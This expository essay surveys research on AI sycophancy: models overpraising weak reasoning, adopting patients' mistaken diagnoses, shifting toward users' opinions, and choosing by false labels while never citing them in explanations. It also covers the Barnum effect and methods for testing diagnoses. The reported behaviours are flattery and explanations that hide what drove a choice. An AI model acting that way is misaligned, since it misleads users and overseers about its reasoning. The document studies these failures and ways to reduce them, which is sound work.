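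Limited evidence suggests that people don't always want models to agree with what they say about themselves. In one of the collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, annotators favoured the less agreeable answer by 7.7 points when users made unsupported claims about themselves. Those claims could include boasts as well as self-criticism, so the result doesn't show which the annotators wanted models to challenge.

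Researchers could test which way models lean by describing the same sound decision in three messages, with the user blaming themselves in the first, defending themselves in the second and giving no opinion in the third. They would need to repeat this with flawed decisions, because a model that always reassured people would do well on the sound ones.

### Praise for weak reasoning

A reply can agree with self-criticism and flatter the user too, for example by praising their self-awareness. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured excess praise separately from agreement. They first estimated how much praise a contribution deserved, given its quality and the user's expected ability. They then calculated

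excess praise = praise given − praise deserved

and counted it as zero if the model gave less praise than the contribution deserved.

Excess praise appeared in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. It was far more common on questions with no clear right answer. Claude's rate was 41.9% and GPT-5.4's was 53.9% on moral reasoning, while Claude's was below 2% on chemistry and economics. One model's reply described the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" as having a "contemplative quality."

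Adding "What do you think?" to the same contributions raised GPT-5.4's rate of overpraise from 7.1% to 15.2% and Claude's from 10.0% to 13.9%. The models most often overpraised insight, describing ordinary remarks as unusually deep or nuanced. A user who explains a decision and asks for an opinion on their reasoning is making a similar request.

How much praise is too much is partly a matter of taste. Two experienced teachers judged replies without special training, and they agreed moderately with each other (κ = 0.58) and less with the researchers (κ = 0.45). But the models' praise also varied little with the quality of the contribution, so it is a poor guide to how well someone reasoned. By the researchers' estimates, GPT-5.4's users deserved about 200 times as much praise in the top tenth of cases as in the bottom tenth, but they received only about four times as much.

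### When patients propose the diagnosis

Medicine is a closer comparison, because patients may propose causes for their symptoms just as users do for their mistakes. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 medical cases in the patient's own words. After the model listed its five most likely diagnoses, a simulated patient argued for a particular belief over three more messages without adding any symptoms.

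When patients wrongly believed they had a particular disease, the models made it their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the belief was close to the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna adopted these close alternatives least often, in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted it, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it in 2.8% of conversations, and the older Gemma 3 27B accepted it in half.

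When patients expressed mild doubt without suggesting an alternative, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average. They often did so even after giving their first diagnosis the highest confidence rating. GPT-5.6 Luna seldom adopted a patient's belief, but it often switched to a third diagnosis that neither it nor the patient had proposed at the start.

On a set of exam-style medical cases, pressure towards a close but wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy by 11 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. If the same happens with reasoning errors, a user who says "I don't think it was overconfidence" may get a new diagnosis without giving the model any new facts. The change would not show that the first diagnosis was wrong or that the second was better.

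The models ran without their "thinking" modes, which might have helped them keep a correct answer. The patients were simulated, and their first messages contained more medical detail than most real patients' would. Manoranjan and colleagues also count every move towards the patient's belief as sycophancy, because the patient gave no new clinical information. This is fair for an invented disease but more debatable for a real one, where the patient's belief could itself be a clue.

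### When a user's opinion is evidence

Users know things about their own thinking that they have not written down, so their opinions deserve some weight. Suppose a model puts the probability of confirmation bias at 30% after reading about a decision. Suppose also that people say "I think it was confirmation bias" in 60% of cases where it was and 30% of cases where it was not. After hearing this from the user, the model should raise its estimate to

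(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 46%

A rise to 46% would be rational, but not a rise to 80%. How large the rise should be depends on how well people can diagnose themselves, which they often do poorly. For example, the students in Buehler and colleagues' experiment hardly mentioned the deadline that had strongly influenced their predictions.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, developed a way to separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to evidence. They asked models for probabilities in three conditions. In the first, the message contained no opinion. In the second, a named third person believed that a certain outcome would occur or a certain judgement was right. In the third, the user held the same belief. The change from the first condition to the second shows how far the model moves in response to an opinion from anyone. The further change in the third condition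 is the measure of sycophancy:

sycophantic shift = log(p_user / (1 − p_user)) − log(p_third / (1 − p_third))

Here p_user is the model's probability when the user holds the belief, and p_third is its probability when a third person does. The logarithms make changes near 0% or 100% comparable to changes near 50%.

Atwell and colleagues tested the method on predictions of how conversations would end and on judgements of what is moral or culturally acceptable. The next table shows how their average shifts, treated as natural logarithms, would change a starting probability of 50%.

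| Model | No opinion | A third person believes it | The user believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 52% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 48% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 49% | 76% |

GPT-4o mini's figure rose ten points from the first column to the last, but eight of those points also appeared when the opinion came from someone other than the user. Comparing only those two columns would therefore have wrongly attributed the whole rise to sycophancy. The two small Llama models, by contrast, did not respond to a third person's opinion but moved a long way towards the user's.

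The method also checks whether a model's final probability follows from its other stated probabilities under Bayes' rule, the formula used in the confirmation bias example. Sycophancy usually increased the error when a model had already overreacted to the evidence, but tended to bring the model closer to the right figure by accident when it had underreacted. A diagnosis can therefore improve after the user gives an opinion, even if the model changed its answer for the wrong reason.

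For a fairer comparison when applying BASIL to reasoning errors, the third person would need to diagnose a decision they had made themselves. Users know more than a bystander about their own decisions, so a model could reasonably give their view extra weight. They have no such special knowledge of whether a stranger's action was moral, so on that question their opinion should count for no more than a third person's. The method may also underestimate sycophancy, because quoting only one person's opinion can hint that the user shares it.

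### Influences missing from the explanation

Experiments with irrelevant labels suggest that reading a model's reasons often fails to reveal sycophancy. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two texts and briefly explain the choice. They added a false label to each text, such as a date or a type of author, and then swapped the labels.

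GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers in 72% of cases when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950. When the labels were swapped, it chose that answer in only 42%. It also favoured answers attributed to experts. Neither model's explanations ever mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, which had not changed.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six models and more kinds of label, including the author's education. Most of the models again never mentioned the dates. When judging factual answers, Gemma 3 27B mentioned them in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%, but the dates still affected their choices. When judging short stories, Gemma never mentioned the dates and Qwen did in only 5% of cases. Swapping the stories' dates changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first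 story by 71 percentage points, but the model never gave the date as a reason.

A date has some relevance to a factual answer, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. But that would give the models a good reason to mention the date, and it would not explain the effect on stories. Each comparison used only 100 pairs of texts, the models are now old, and the request for a brief explanation may have led them to leave things out.

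The labels were also not opinions from a user, but if a user's suggestion works the same way, a model that answers "confirmation bias" because the user proposed it will still support the diagnosis with details from the user's story. Those details would look the same whether or not the suggestion had affected the answer. The user could learn more by asking about the same events in a new conversation, without the suggestion.

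## Why people accept unfounded accounts of themselves

A user who leaves their own theory out of their question still has to decide whether to believe the answer. Checking whether it sounds like them is a natural but weak test, because people also recognise themselves in descriptions that contain nothing specific to them. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who tried to have something for everybody.

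### One description for 39 students

Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, demonstrated the effect on his introductory psychology class. The 39 students had asked to take a personality test he had designed, which listed hobbies, job duties, personal characteristics and secret hopes. A week later, he gave each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", mostly taken from a news-stand astrology book. He used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat the students two places apart so that they wouldn't see each other's sketches.

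The students rated the test and the sketch from 0 to 5, then marked each statement as true, false or uncertain. The sketch's average rating was 4.3, and all but one student gave the test a 4 or a 5. On average, the students marked 10.2 statements as true.

People accept many of these statements because they fit, as Dickson and Kelly (1985) point out in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, a review of later research. The students' acceptance therefore doesn't show that they knew nothing about themselves. Their mistake was to treat the fit as evidence that the test worked. The number of statements a student accepted had no clear relation to their rating of the test. One student accepted only five of the 13 statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the test a 4.

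Sixteen students gave the sketch a perfect score, but only two had marked every statement in it as true, so at least 14 gave top ratings to a description they had partly doubted or rejected.

The students accepted some statements much more readily than others. All but one agreed that they sometimes had serious doubts about whether they had made the right decision. Only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were "pretty unrealistic", while nine disagreed and 18 were uncertain. The statement about aspirations is the closest of the 13 to a diagnosis of optimism bias, so people may accept that diagnosis less readily than a vague remark about doubt.

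Three weeks after revealing the trick, Forer asked 32 of the students to recall their ratings. Of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5, eight remembered a lower rating, and nobody in the class remembered a higher one. He attributed this to wounded self-esteem. People who remember doubting such a description may have believed it at the time.

In a 1984 experiment described by Dickson and Kelly, Harris and Greene included real personality sketches for comparison, which Forer had not. People rated a vague Barnum description as more accurate but less individual than one based on their own answers to an established personality questionnaire.

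### What makes a description more convincing

Most later researchers kept Forer's procedure and varied one part of it. In most of the studies that Dickson and Kelly review, people more readily accepted a description presented as specifically about them than one presented as true of people in general. People also preferred favourable descriptions in every study but one, which used a weaker measure of acceptance.

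The source of a description mattered less. People accepted descriptions from inexperienced students about as readily as those from a psychologist, and they accepted computer printouts no more readily than handwritten notes. The source's status mattered mainly for unfavourable descriptions, which people accepted more readily from someone of high standing.

A chatbot's reply can seem personal because it answers the user's own message and repeats details from it, such as a supplier's warning or a missed deadline. But the diagnosis may fit almost anyone with a late project.

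Dickson and Kelly also warn that clients' praise can encourage clinicians to be vague, because clients may praise general statements more than accurate, specific ones. Training models on users' ratings could encourage vagueness in the same way, although this is an inference from research on people.

### A diagnosis that fits almost anyone

The review quotes Sundberg's 1955 classification of the statements in such descriptions. Each type has an obvious equivalent in a reply about a late project.

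| Type of statement | Sundberg's example | Equivalent for the late project |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "you enjoy a certain amount of change and variety in life" | "You sometimes hold on to your first view too long" |
| Double-headed | "you are generally cheerful and optimistic but get depressed at times" | "You plan carefully, but you can be hasty under pressure" |
| Typical of the person's group | "you find that study is not always easy" | "You find it hard to judge how long a project will take" |
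| Favourable | "you are forceful and well-liked by others" | "You are unusually willing to examine your own mistakes" |

The statement "You sometimes hold on to your first view too long" is true of anyone who has done so a few times. It doesn't specify how often or how long, so it is hard to think of anyone for whom it would be false. A planner who reads it will probably remember an occasion that fits, even if their projects always finish on time.

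The value of that recognition depends on how much more often it occurs in people who really have the tendency. Suppose that 20% of people hold on to their first view much more than others do. Suppose also that 95% of them recognise themselves in the sentence, as do 90% of everyone else. The chance that a person who recognises themselves has the tendency is then

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90) ≈ 21%

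The feeling of recognition has raised the probability by only one percentage point.

A more specific sentence would be, "On at least seven of your last ten projects, you kept the original finishing date after someone warned you that it was unrealistic." The person can check this against old plans and emails. If it matches the records of 60% of people with the tendency and 5% of everyone else, a match raises the probability that the person has the tendency from 20% to 75%. These figures are invented too, but the second sentence is better evidence because it would be wrong about most people.

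Even a match would not show that this tendency made the latest project late. The person might also have been right to ignore the warnings because they were poor.

Specific feedback helps only if someone checks it. Dickson and Kelly report that people can often tell true feedback from false when it is specific, but they also cite research in which students gave some credence to specific descriptions that were wrong. A planner who feels that "seven of your last ten" sounds about right, and doesn't look at the records, learns little more than they would from vague feedback.

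*The Barnum Effect*, a Cal State Fullerton teaching page, concludes that "Self-validation is no validation." This is a little too strong, since a person's agreement is some evidence when people without the trait would usually disagree. Asking people whether a description captures them as unique individuals can help show whether their agreement is evidence. When Greene asked students this about a Barnum description in 1977, they realised that it would describe their classmates just as well.

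### Fictitious predictions from an "AI model"

*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) tested whether people would believe invented predictions about their own behaviour. After exclusions, 238 people recruited online gave their time and place of birth, took a short personality test and played an investment game with an imaginary $10,000. They expected three personalised predictions about their future investing, based on astrology, their personality and an AI model's analysis of their game.

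In fact, Lee had prepared the predictions in advance. Half the participants, chosen at random, read that they made rational decisions and that their investments would do better than average. The other half read that they were impulsive and emotional, and that their investments would do worse. Everyone rated all three predictions on scales from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Flattering predictions | Unflattering predictions |
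|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4.89 | 3.70 |
| Personalised | 5.18 | 3.70 |
| Reliable | 4.07 | 3.32 |
| Useful | 4.34 | 3.61 |

After adjusting for differences between participants, Lee estimates that people rated the flattering predictions 36% higher than the unflattering ones for validity, 42% higher for personalisation, 27% higher for reliability and 22% higher for usefulness. The differences in points are easier to interpret, because the percentages would be larger if the same scale were numbered from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7. The unflattering predictions scored below the midpoint of 4 on every measure, so people did not believe everything they read.

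Flattery may not explain the whole gap. Dickson and Kelly note that making a description more favourable can also change how many people it is true of. The participants may have included more careful investors than impulsive ones, and the experiment did not track their later investments to check.

Unlike Forer's statements, the flattering prediction must have been false for some readers, because not everyone can do better than average. Readers still rated its validity well above the midpoint. A claim that could be false can therefore convince readers who can't yet check it.

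People rated the AI predictions about as valid as personality-based ones and about 0.7 points more valid than astrology-based ones. The difference between flattering and unflattering versions was similar for all three sources.

Lee also found that people rated the AI predictions as more valid if they had stronger paranormal beliefs, a more positive attitude to AI or more interest in their own investing. An increase of one standard deviation in paranormal belief was associated with a rating about 0.4 points higher. Older and more conscientious people were more sceptical. A preference for analytical thinking, together with skill at problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, had no clear effect. Familiarity with AI had no clear effect either, so knowing about the technology may not do much to protect people from believing such predictions.

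People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), which reports the same experiment, connects this with "rational superstition", an irrational trust in technology that seems scientific. At least part of the correlation has a simpler explanation. In the published examples, the three predictions are almost identical after their opening sentences, so someone who thought the text described them well had reason to rate all three highly, whatever they thought of astrology.

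### Chatbots as fortune-tellers

Outside the laboratory, some people ask chatbots for accounts of themselves, even though these accounts have no factual basis. In *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied people who used the Chinese model DeepSeek to tell their fortunes. They collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments from the social media platform Xiaohongshu, and interviewed 26 users and six professional diviners. They then used a language model to classify each post and comment by how strongly the writer seemed to believe the readings.

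About 43% expressed belief, 18% expressed disbelief, and the rest were neutral or unclear. Many believers said the chatbot's account matched their own lives. One was impressed that it had suggested a career in finance or social media, because they were studying financial management and ran a student council's online accounts.

Li and colleagues attribute much of this acceptance to the Barnum effect and to people remembering the readings that seemed right. One interviewee's boyfriend regularly asked DeepSeek to interpret tarot cards and tell him whether he had committed a traffic violation. DeepSeek sometimes answered that the police might have spotted him but had been too lazy to write a ticket. If no ticket arrived, that reading seemed correct whether or not any police officer had seen him. By contrast, another user could tell on 8 April that a prediction had failed, because the job offer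 it forecast by 7 April had not come.

Users did test the readings in other ways. Some asked the same question twice and lost faith when the answers conflicted. Others compared several models and took agreement as a sign of accuracy, although models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Users also exchanged and refined prompts to get "more accurate" readings, but someone can keep changing a prompt until the answer feels right even if none of the answers contains any real information.

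These figures don't measure how common such beliefs are. The comments came from people who had found posts about DeepSeek and divination, and people who tried it once and were unimpressed had less reason to comment. One person could write many comments. Some may have praised a reading out of custom, since users sometimes comment to "catch" another person's good luck. The platform's users are mostly young women, and agreement between the classifying model's labels and those of human coders was only moderate to substantial.

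A diagnosis of a reasoning error also differs from a horoscope because it may have a factual basis. The study is still relevant because people in it accepted a chatbot's account when details matched their lives, and users also accept a diagnosis when it matches their memory of a project.

### Approval as a guide to accuracy

If recognition is a poor guide, a user might rely instead on whether an assistant seems trustworthy and helpful. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared these impressions with how well a model resisted pressure to change its answers, using four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and remain respectful. Two sycophantic versions were told to support the user, one mildly and one strongly, and the fourth received no special instructions.

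On a set of factual questions, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong or different answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. On a general knowledge test without this pressure, all four scored between 53% and 55%.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each use one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version lower than the ordinary one, by about 0.8 points for respect, 0.6 for satisfaction and 0.5 for trust. The sycophantic versions did not differ clearly from the ordinary one on any of these. Cheng and colleagues had likewise found that people trusted supportive replies more.

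This doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the study measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in policy discussions, where participants had no answer key. The versions also differed in warmth and tone, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. But someone asking about their own reasoning has no answer key either, and their satisfaction with the reply could reflect its manner more than its accuracy.

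People became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary version. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested weakened the evidence for a difference among all four versions. A drop in confidence would help someone who had been overconfident, but the researchers had no way to tell who had been.

### Are unflattering diagnoses more trustworthy?

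Since people tend to prefer praise, a diagnosis that hurts may seem more likely to be honest. This is partly reasonable, because a model that criticises a user who clearly wanted reassurance has at least not given in to that pressure. In Naveed and Fain's study, the objective version was both the least liked and the most accurate under pressure.

However, that version was accurate because it was instructed to weigh the evidence, not because it got low ratings. A model instructed to be harsh to everyone would probably also get low ratings, but that would not make its diagnoses any better.

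Forer's results show that criticism can be as widely accepted as praise. Of his 39 students, 38 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, and 35 that they were "worrisome and insecure inside". Nearly everyone has avoided an unwelcome fact at some point, so a chatbot that replies "You avoid facts that threaten your plans" could say this to almost anyone, even though it sounds tougher than one that blames bad luck. As with a kind diagnosis, we can ask how many people it would be wrong about.

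Harsh diagnoses may also please some users. A person who wants to seem self-aware can take pride in accepting a painful truth, and "I know I have a problem with confirmation bias" may impress colleagues. None of these experiments tested this idea. Lee's participants rated unflattering predictions lower on average, but some people may still enjoy them. The participants also hadn't asked for criticism, whereas people who ask a chatbot what went wrong in their thinking often have.

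### Can a false account still be useful?

A defender of these diagnoses could reply that they don't have to be accurate to be useful. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells the planner that they held on to their first view too long. The planner rereads their notes to check, and notices that the plan left out a safety inspection.

But the planner benefited from rereading the notes, and a neutral question such as "What did you know on the day you made the forecast?" might have had the same effect. As with forecasting advice, we could tell whether the diagnosis itself improves later decisions only by comparing it with such a question.

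Some evidence suggests an account can help without being true. One of Li and colleagues' interviewees, who was preparing for a postgraduate entrance exam, said the readings made her less anxious even though she didn't believe them. Simulated pupils also improved as much when their tutor had the wrong diagnosis as when it had the right one. But the interviewee described only comfort, and the pupils may have improved because general tutoring was enough.

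Revising more after criticism does not guarantee a better result either. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. People who used the objective version added an average of 15 words, while those who used the mildly sycophantic version added 7, but the quality of the final emails did not differ clearly. A language model graded the emails, and the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

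Dickson and Kelly's review of research on the Barnum effect lists a 1979 study by Halperin and Snyder on how enhanced feedback from psychological tests affects treatment outcomes, but does not discuss its results. Even if such feedback helped people in treatment, that would not show that a false diagnosis improves their reasoning.

A false account can also change how people see themselves. In a 1974 experiment that Dickson and Kelly describe, Delaney and Woodyard gave people astrological profiles describing them as either high or low in dominance and in liking for change. Those with the "high" profile then rated themselves higher on these traits in a personality questionnaire. It is unclear whether their behaviour changed. If a chatbot's diagnosis has the same effect, a planner told they are overconfident may describe themselves that way in the next conversation. The chatbot could then treat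 this description as further evidence of overconfidence.

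## How to test a diagnosis and make it more reliable

People can recognise themselves in a false diagnosis and may do better after receiving one. A stricter test than recognition or improvement is to use the diagnosis to predict what the person will do next, then check whether they do it.

### Predicting the next wrong answer

BUGGY, a computer program from the 1970s, applied this test to school arithmetic. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) set out to explain why a pupil makes a mistake, not just identify it. They treated many wrong answers as the result of correctly following a faulty procedure. The program contained the steps of ordinary subtraction and faulty versions of those steps. It could swap in a faulty version to calculate how a pupil with that fault would answer any problem.

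Suppose a pupil answers 52 − 38 = 26. The right answer is 14, but someone who always takes the smaller digit from the larger would get 26 (8 − 2 = 6 and 5 − 3 = 2). If the pupil is doing this, they should answer 34 when asked for 71 − 45, and a teacher can write that prediction down before the pupil sees the problem. A pupil who understands borrowing and slipped the first time would probably get the right answer, 26.

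The second problem has to be one where each explanation leads to a different answer. 57 − 23 would not help, because the faulty procedure and the correct one both give 34.

A successful prediction can be strong evidence for a diagnosis. Suppose the teacher thinks the diagnosis is 50% likely, and that 95% of pupils with this fault would give 34 as the answer to 71 − 45, compared with 2% of other pupils. If the pupil answers 34, the diagnosis becomes 98% likely.

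*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a game version of BUGGY in which teachers diagnosed a simulated pupil. One team saw 17 + 5 = 13, tried two more problems, and concluded that the pupil was adding the carried digit back into the same column, so that 12 became 1 + 2 = 3. This explanation predicts 51 for 21 + 39, but the pupil answered 15. The pupil also answered 21 to 51 + 1707. Adding up all the digits in each problem gives all three answers. If the team had started teaching after their first diagnosis, they would have corrected a mistake the pupil wasn't making.

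The same report describes a real pupil whose teacher thought for much of the school year that his mistakes were random. But whenever a column added up to 10 or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. In one word problem, he correctly set up the sum 2975 + 1828 but answered 3191, which is the result his faulty rule gives. The teacher wrongly concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

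Prediction has limits even in arithmetic. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that programs of this kind could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed. VanLehn, in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, describes "bug migration", in which one fault soon replaces another. So if a prediction fails a month later, the diagnosis may still have been right when the teacher made it.

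### Can language models make these predictions?

In *MalruleLib*, Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) gave nine language models a similar task. The "students" were programs that each consistently applied one of 101 faulty rules documented by education researchers. One student evaluated √(x² + 25) at x = 8 and answered 13, as if the square root of a sum were the sum of the square roots. The model then had to predict how the student would answer a different problem, such as finding the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. The faulty rule gives 11, while the right answer is about 8.5.

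| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems correctly | 66% |
| Predict the student's answer to a problem in the same format | 56% |
| Predict the answer to a problem in a different format | 40% |
| The same, after also seeing the student's working | 46% |
| Predict the answer from a description of the faulty rule, with no example | 32% |

The last result suggests that a model can have the right description of a misconception and still fail to work out what follows from it. This may be partly because developers train models to correct mistakes rather than imitate them. The best model reached 61% on problems in a different format when given the student's working. All nine models are small or medium-sized by current standards, so newer ones may do better. But real pupils are less consistent than these simulated ones.

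A weaker check is whether the supposed misconception reproduces the mistake that prompted the diagnosis. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) used this check to select training examples, and models trained on them became better at inferring misconceptions from wrong answers. The check can rule out explanations that don't fit the mistake, but several may remain, as they did for the pupil who answered 14 for 7².

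### Why everyday judgement is harder

A diagnosis of "optimism bias" implies that a person's forecasts will be too hopeful on average, but it doesn't predict an exact answer. Their next project could still finish early. One late finish is therefore grounds only for suspicion, whereas a teacher who correctly predicts a student's exact answer to a subtraction problem can be almost certain of the diagnosis.

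More observations would help, but a project may take months, whereas a pupil can answer ten subtraction problems in a few minutes. Circumstances also change between projects, so a failed prediction could reflect a new supplier or an easier task rather than a wrong diagnosis. A planner who knows the diagnosis may also allow extra time because of it, which would make a correct diagnosis look wrong.

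A more specific diagnosis is easier to test. For example, "You leave out work that other people control, such as inspections and deliveries" predicts delays in that work. A rival explanation, "You underestimate how long your own work takes", predicts delays in the person's own tasks. Each project then provides evidence from several tasks instead of just one finishing date.

### A matching test for vague diagnoses

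A matching test can identify diagnoses that are too vague to predict anything. A tester removes names and other identifying details from a diagnosis and gives it to a reader who doesn't know the person. The reader also gets five records of decisions, one from that person and four from people in similar situations, and must pick the one the diagnosis describes. "You sometimes hold on to your first view too long" could fit all five, so the reader would have to guess.

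A guess is right one time in five. If the reader repeats the test with ten diagnoses and fresh records each time, guessing gives two correct matches on average. The chance of at least six is

P(X ≥ 6) = Σ C(10, i) × 0.2ⁱ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 6 to 10, ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. Six correct matches would therefore be good evidence that the diagnoses contain real information about the people. Fewer than six would not prove that they are empty. If the diagnoses led readers to the right record half the time, a reader would still get six or more right in only 38% of such tests.

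Using fresh records each time matters because ten readers of the same five records could all notice the same giveaway. The test is therefore better for judging a chatbot's diagnoses in general than for judging one diagnosis, which a reader would match correctly 20% of the time by guessing.

*Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?* (Greenberg and Ferretti, 2024) reports a similar test of 152 astrologers. They received detailed information about 12 people and tried to pick each person's real birth chart from five options. They got 2.49 right on average, compared with 2.4 expected from guessing, and nobody got more than five. The five who called themselves world-class experts thought they had got about ten right, but averaged 2.2.

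A description with real content can pass a simpler test, in which people try to tell their own personality profile from a false one. In *Science versus the stars* (2008), 52 students did this better than chance with profiles based on an established questionnaire, but not with astrological ones. This shows that the questionnaire profiles were specific to the students, but not that they contained anything the students didn't already know, since the students had answered the questionnaire themselves.

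Passing a matching test doesn't show that a diagnosis has the cause right. "This planner's inspections usually run late" might be easy to match whether the planner is too hopeful or the inspector is slow. The five records should differ from those the chatbot used, because a summary of a record is easy to match to that record.

### What different safeguards can do

A user can run these tests after a diagnosis, but can also prevent some mistakes beforehand by changing the information they give the model and what they require in its answer.

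| Safeguard | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the outcome | The influence of knowing how things turned out | Hindsight in an account the person wrote afterwards |
| Hide that the work is the user's own | A reason to take the user's side | One-sided wording and missing facts |
| Allow "not enough evidence" | The need to name a cause every time | A model's tendency to name one anyway |
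| Ask for rival explanations | Reliance on the first plausible story | The risk of choosing the wrong rival or never listing the true cause |
| Require the exact passage | Diagnoses with no basis in the record | Passages that only sound biased |
| Hold back part of the record | The chance to fit the diagnosis to every case | Rivals that make the same predictions, and records made up mostly of failures |

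Hiding the outcome is better than asking a model to disregard it. Nakayashiki told models to judge a decision only on what the agent knew beforehand, but the lessons they drew from an unlucky failure still made them more likely to choose the worse tool next time. An outcome can also be a fair reason to look for missing facts, so the user could reveal it after the first answer. If the diagnosis then changes, the user should ask which new fact justifies the change.

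Some evidence supports not telling the model whose work it is. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Wang and colleagues that found more sycophancy when a user expressed an opinion in the first person than in the third. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites a similar result from Dubois and colleagues, who also found more sycophancy in response to statements than to questions. Asking "Was this planner's forecast reasonable?" is therefore a safer start than saying "I think I was overconfident."

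*The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) explains why a model needs the option to withhold a diagnosis. It examined pupils' explanations of their answers to mathematics questions. These explanations averaged only 16 words, and if a grader can answer only "misconception" or "no misconception", a pupil who has written too little may get a false diagnosis. The option to withhold isn't enough by itself, since the models Cohn and colleagues tested had it but used it less than half as often as the researchers did.

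Requiring a diagnosis to cite an exact passage is useful only if the record shows how the person reached their conclusion. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to reproduce algebra mistakes. The models failed to learn the misconceptions from final answers alone, however many examples they saw. They needed the intermediate steps, which showed where each mistake entered. Likewise, diagnosing the reasoning behind a forecast of "80%" requires the planner's task list and time estimates.

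The best time to write such a record is before anyone knows the outcome or criticises the decision. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested this idea on five Gemini models' own work. In one set of code reviews, mistaken complaints led the models to break between 9% and 28% of the requirements their code had met. When the models first wrote down their main claims, evidence and confidence, that share fell to 0.2% or less. Writing the same record after reading the complaint gave very little of the benefit. The gain varied on other tasks. On hard academic questions, for example, one model's rate of abandoning correct answers fell from 70.2% to 14.9%, but the strongest model's fell only from 7.5% to 6.2%. The study did not involve people's reasoning, but it supports writing down the evidence early.

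### Asking a copy that doesn't know

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared hiding information from a model with asking the model to ignore it. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about cleaning, and asked each model which side it took. Both people's accounts always appeared in full, and the researchers changed only their order and the labels showing which one was the user's.

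When the test changed which account was the user's, GPT-4.1's answer shifted by an average of 9.3 on a log-odds scale, enough to turn a 1% chance of taking one side into a 99% chance. Qwen's average shift was 16.1. Asking GPT-4.1 to ignore which person was the user, or to imagine not knowing, reduced the shift but did not remove it. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other person instead. Qwen strongly favoured the user under all of these instructions.

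The researchers then showed each model the answer from a copy of itself that had read the same dispute with neutral labels, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". Qwen followed the copy's answer in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. Both models still favoured the user, but much less than under any of the instructions. GPT-4.1 followed the copy more often when the copy sided with the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Christian and Mazor consider this evidence of intentional sycophancy, but the user's label may just have influenced the final answer again. A person can skip the model's final answer and read the copy's answer directly.

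Another of their experiments shows why the copy needs a new conversation. The models made decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with or without information about race and gender. Asking GPT-4.1 to answer as if it didn't know this information increased the average gap between its answers and those it gave without the information from 3.9 to 9.2 on the log-odds scale. The gap was still 7.3 when the researchers added a version without the information to the same conversation and told the model to consider only that version. Telling a chatbot to forget that a project finished late may therefore fail too.

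Users should not rely on a model to arrange the blinding on its own. In the disputes, the models rarely consulted a copy without help, and when they did, they often gave it too little information. The study used two older models, and its disputes had no correct answers. It shows that blinding can remove the influence of the user's identity, but a blinded diagnosis may still be wrong.

### Investigating before naming a cause

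Once the biasing information is gone, the model still has to choose between explanations. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) presents an "evidence-first" method for this and tests it on technical faults, not on people. The method treats a user's theory, such as "I think the valve is faulty", as one possible cause and counts only the user's observations, such as "The pump hums but does not start", as evidence.

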